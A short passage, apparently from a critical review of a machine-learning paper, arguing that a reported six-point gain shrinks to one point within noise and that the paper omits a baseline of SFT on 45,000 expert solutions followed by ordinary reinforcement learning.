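The six-point gain has shrunk to one point, which is less than a third of a question on a single test and well within the noise. The paper also doesn't test SFT on the 45,000 expert solutions followed by ordinary reinforcement learning, the comparison that a developer with those solutions would need most.
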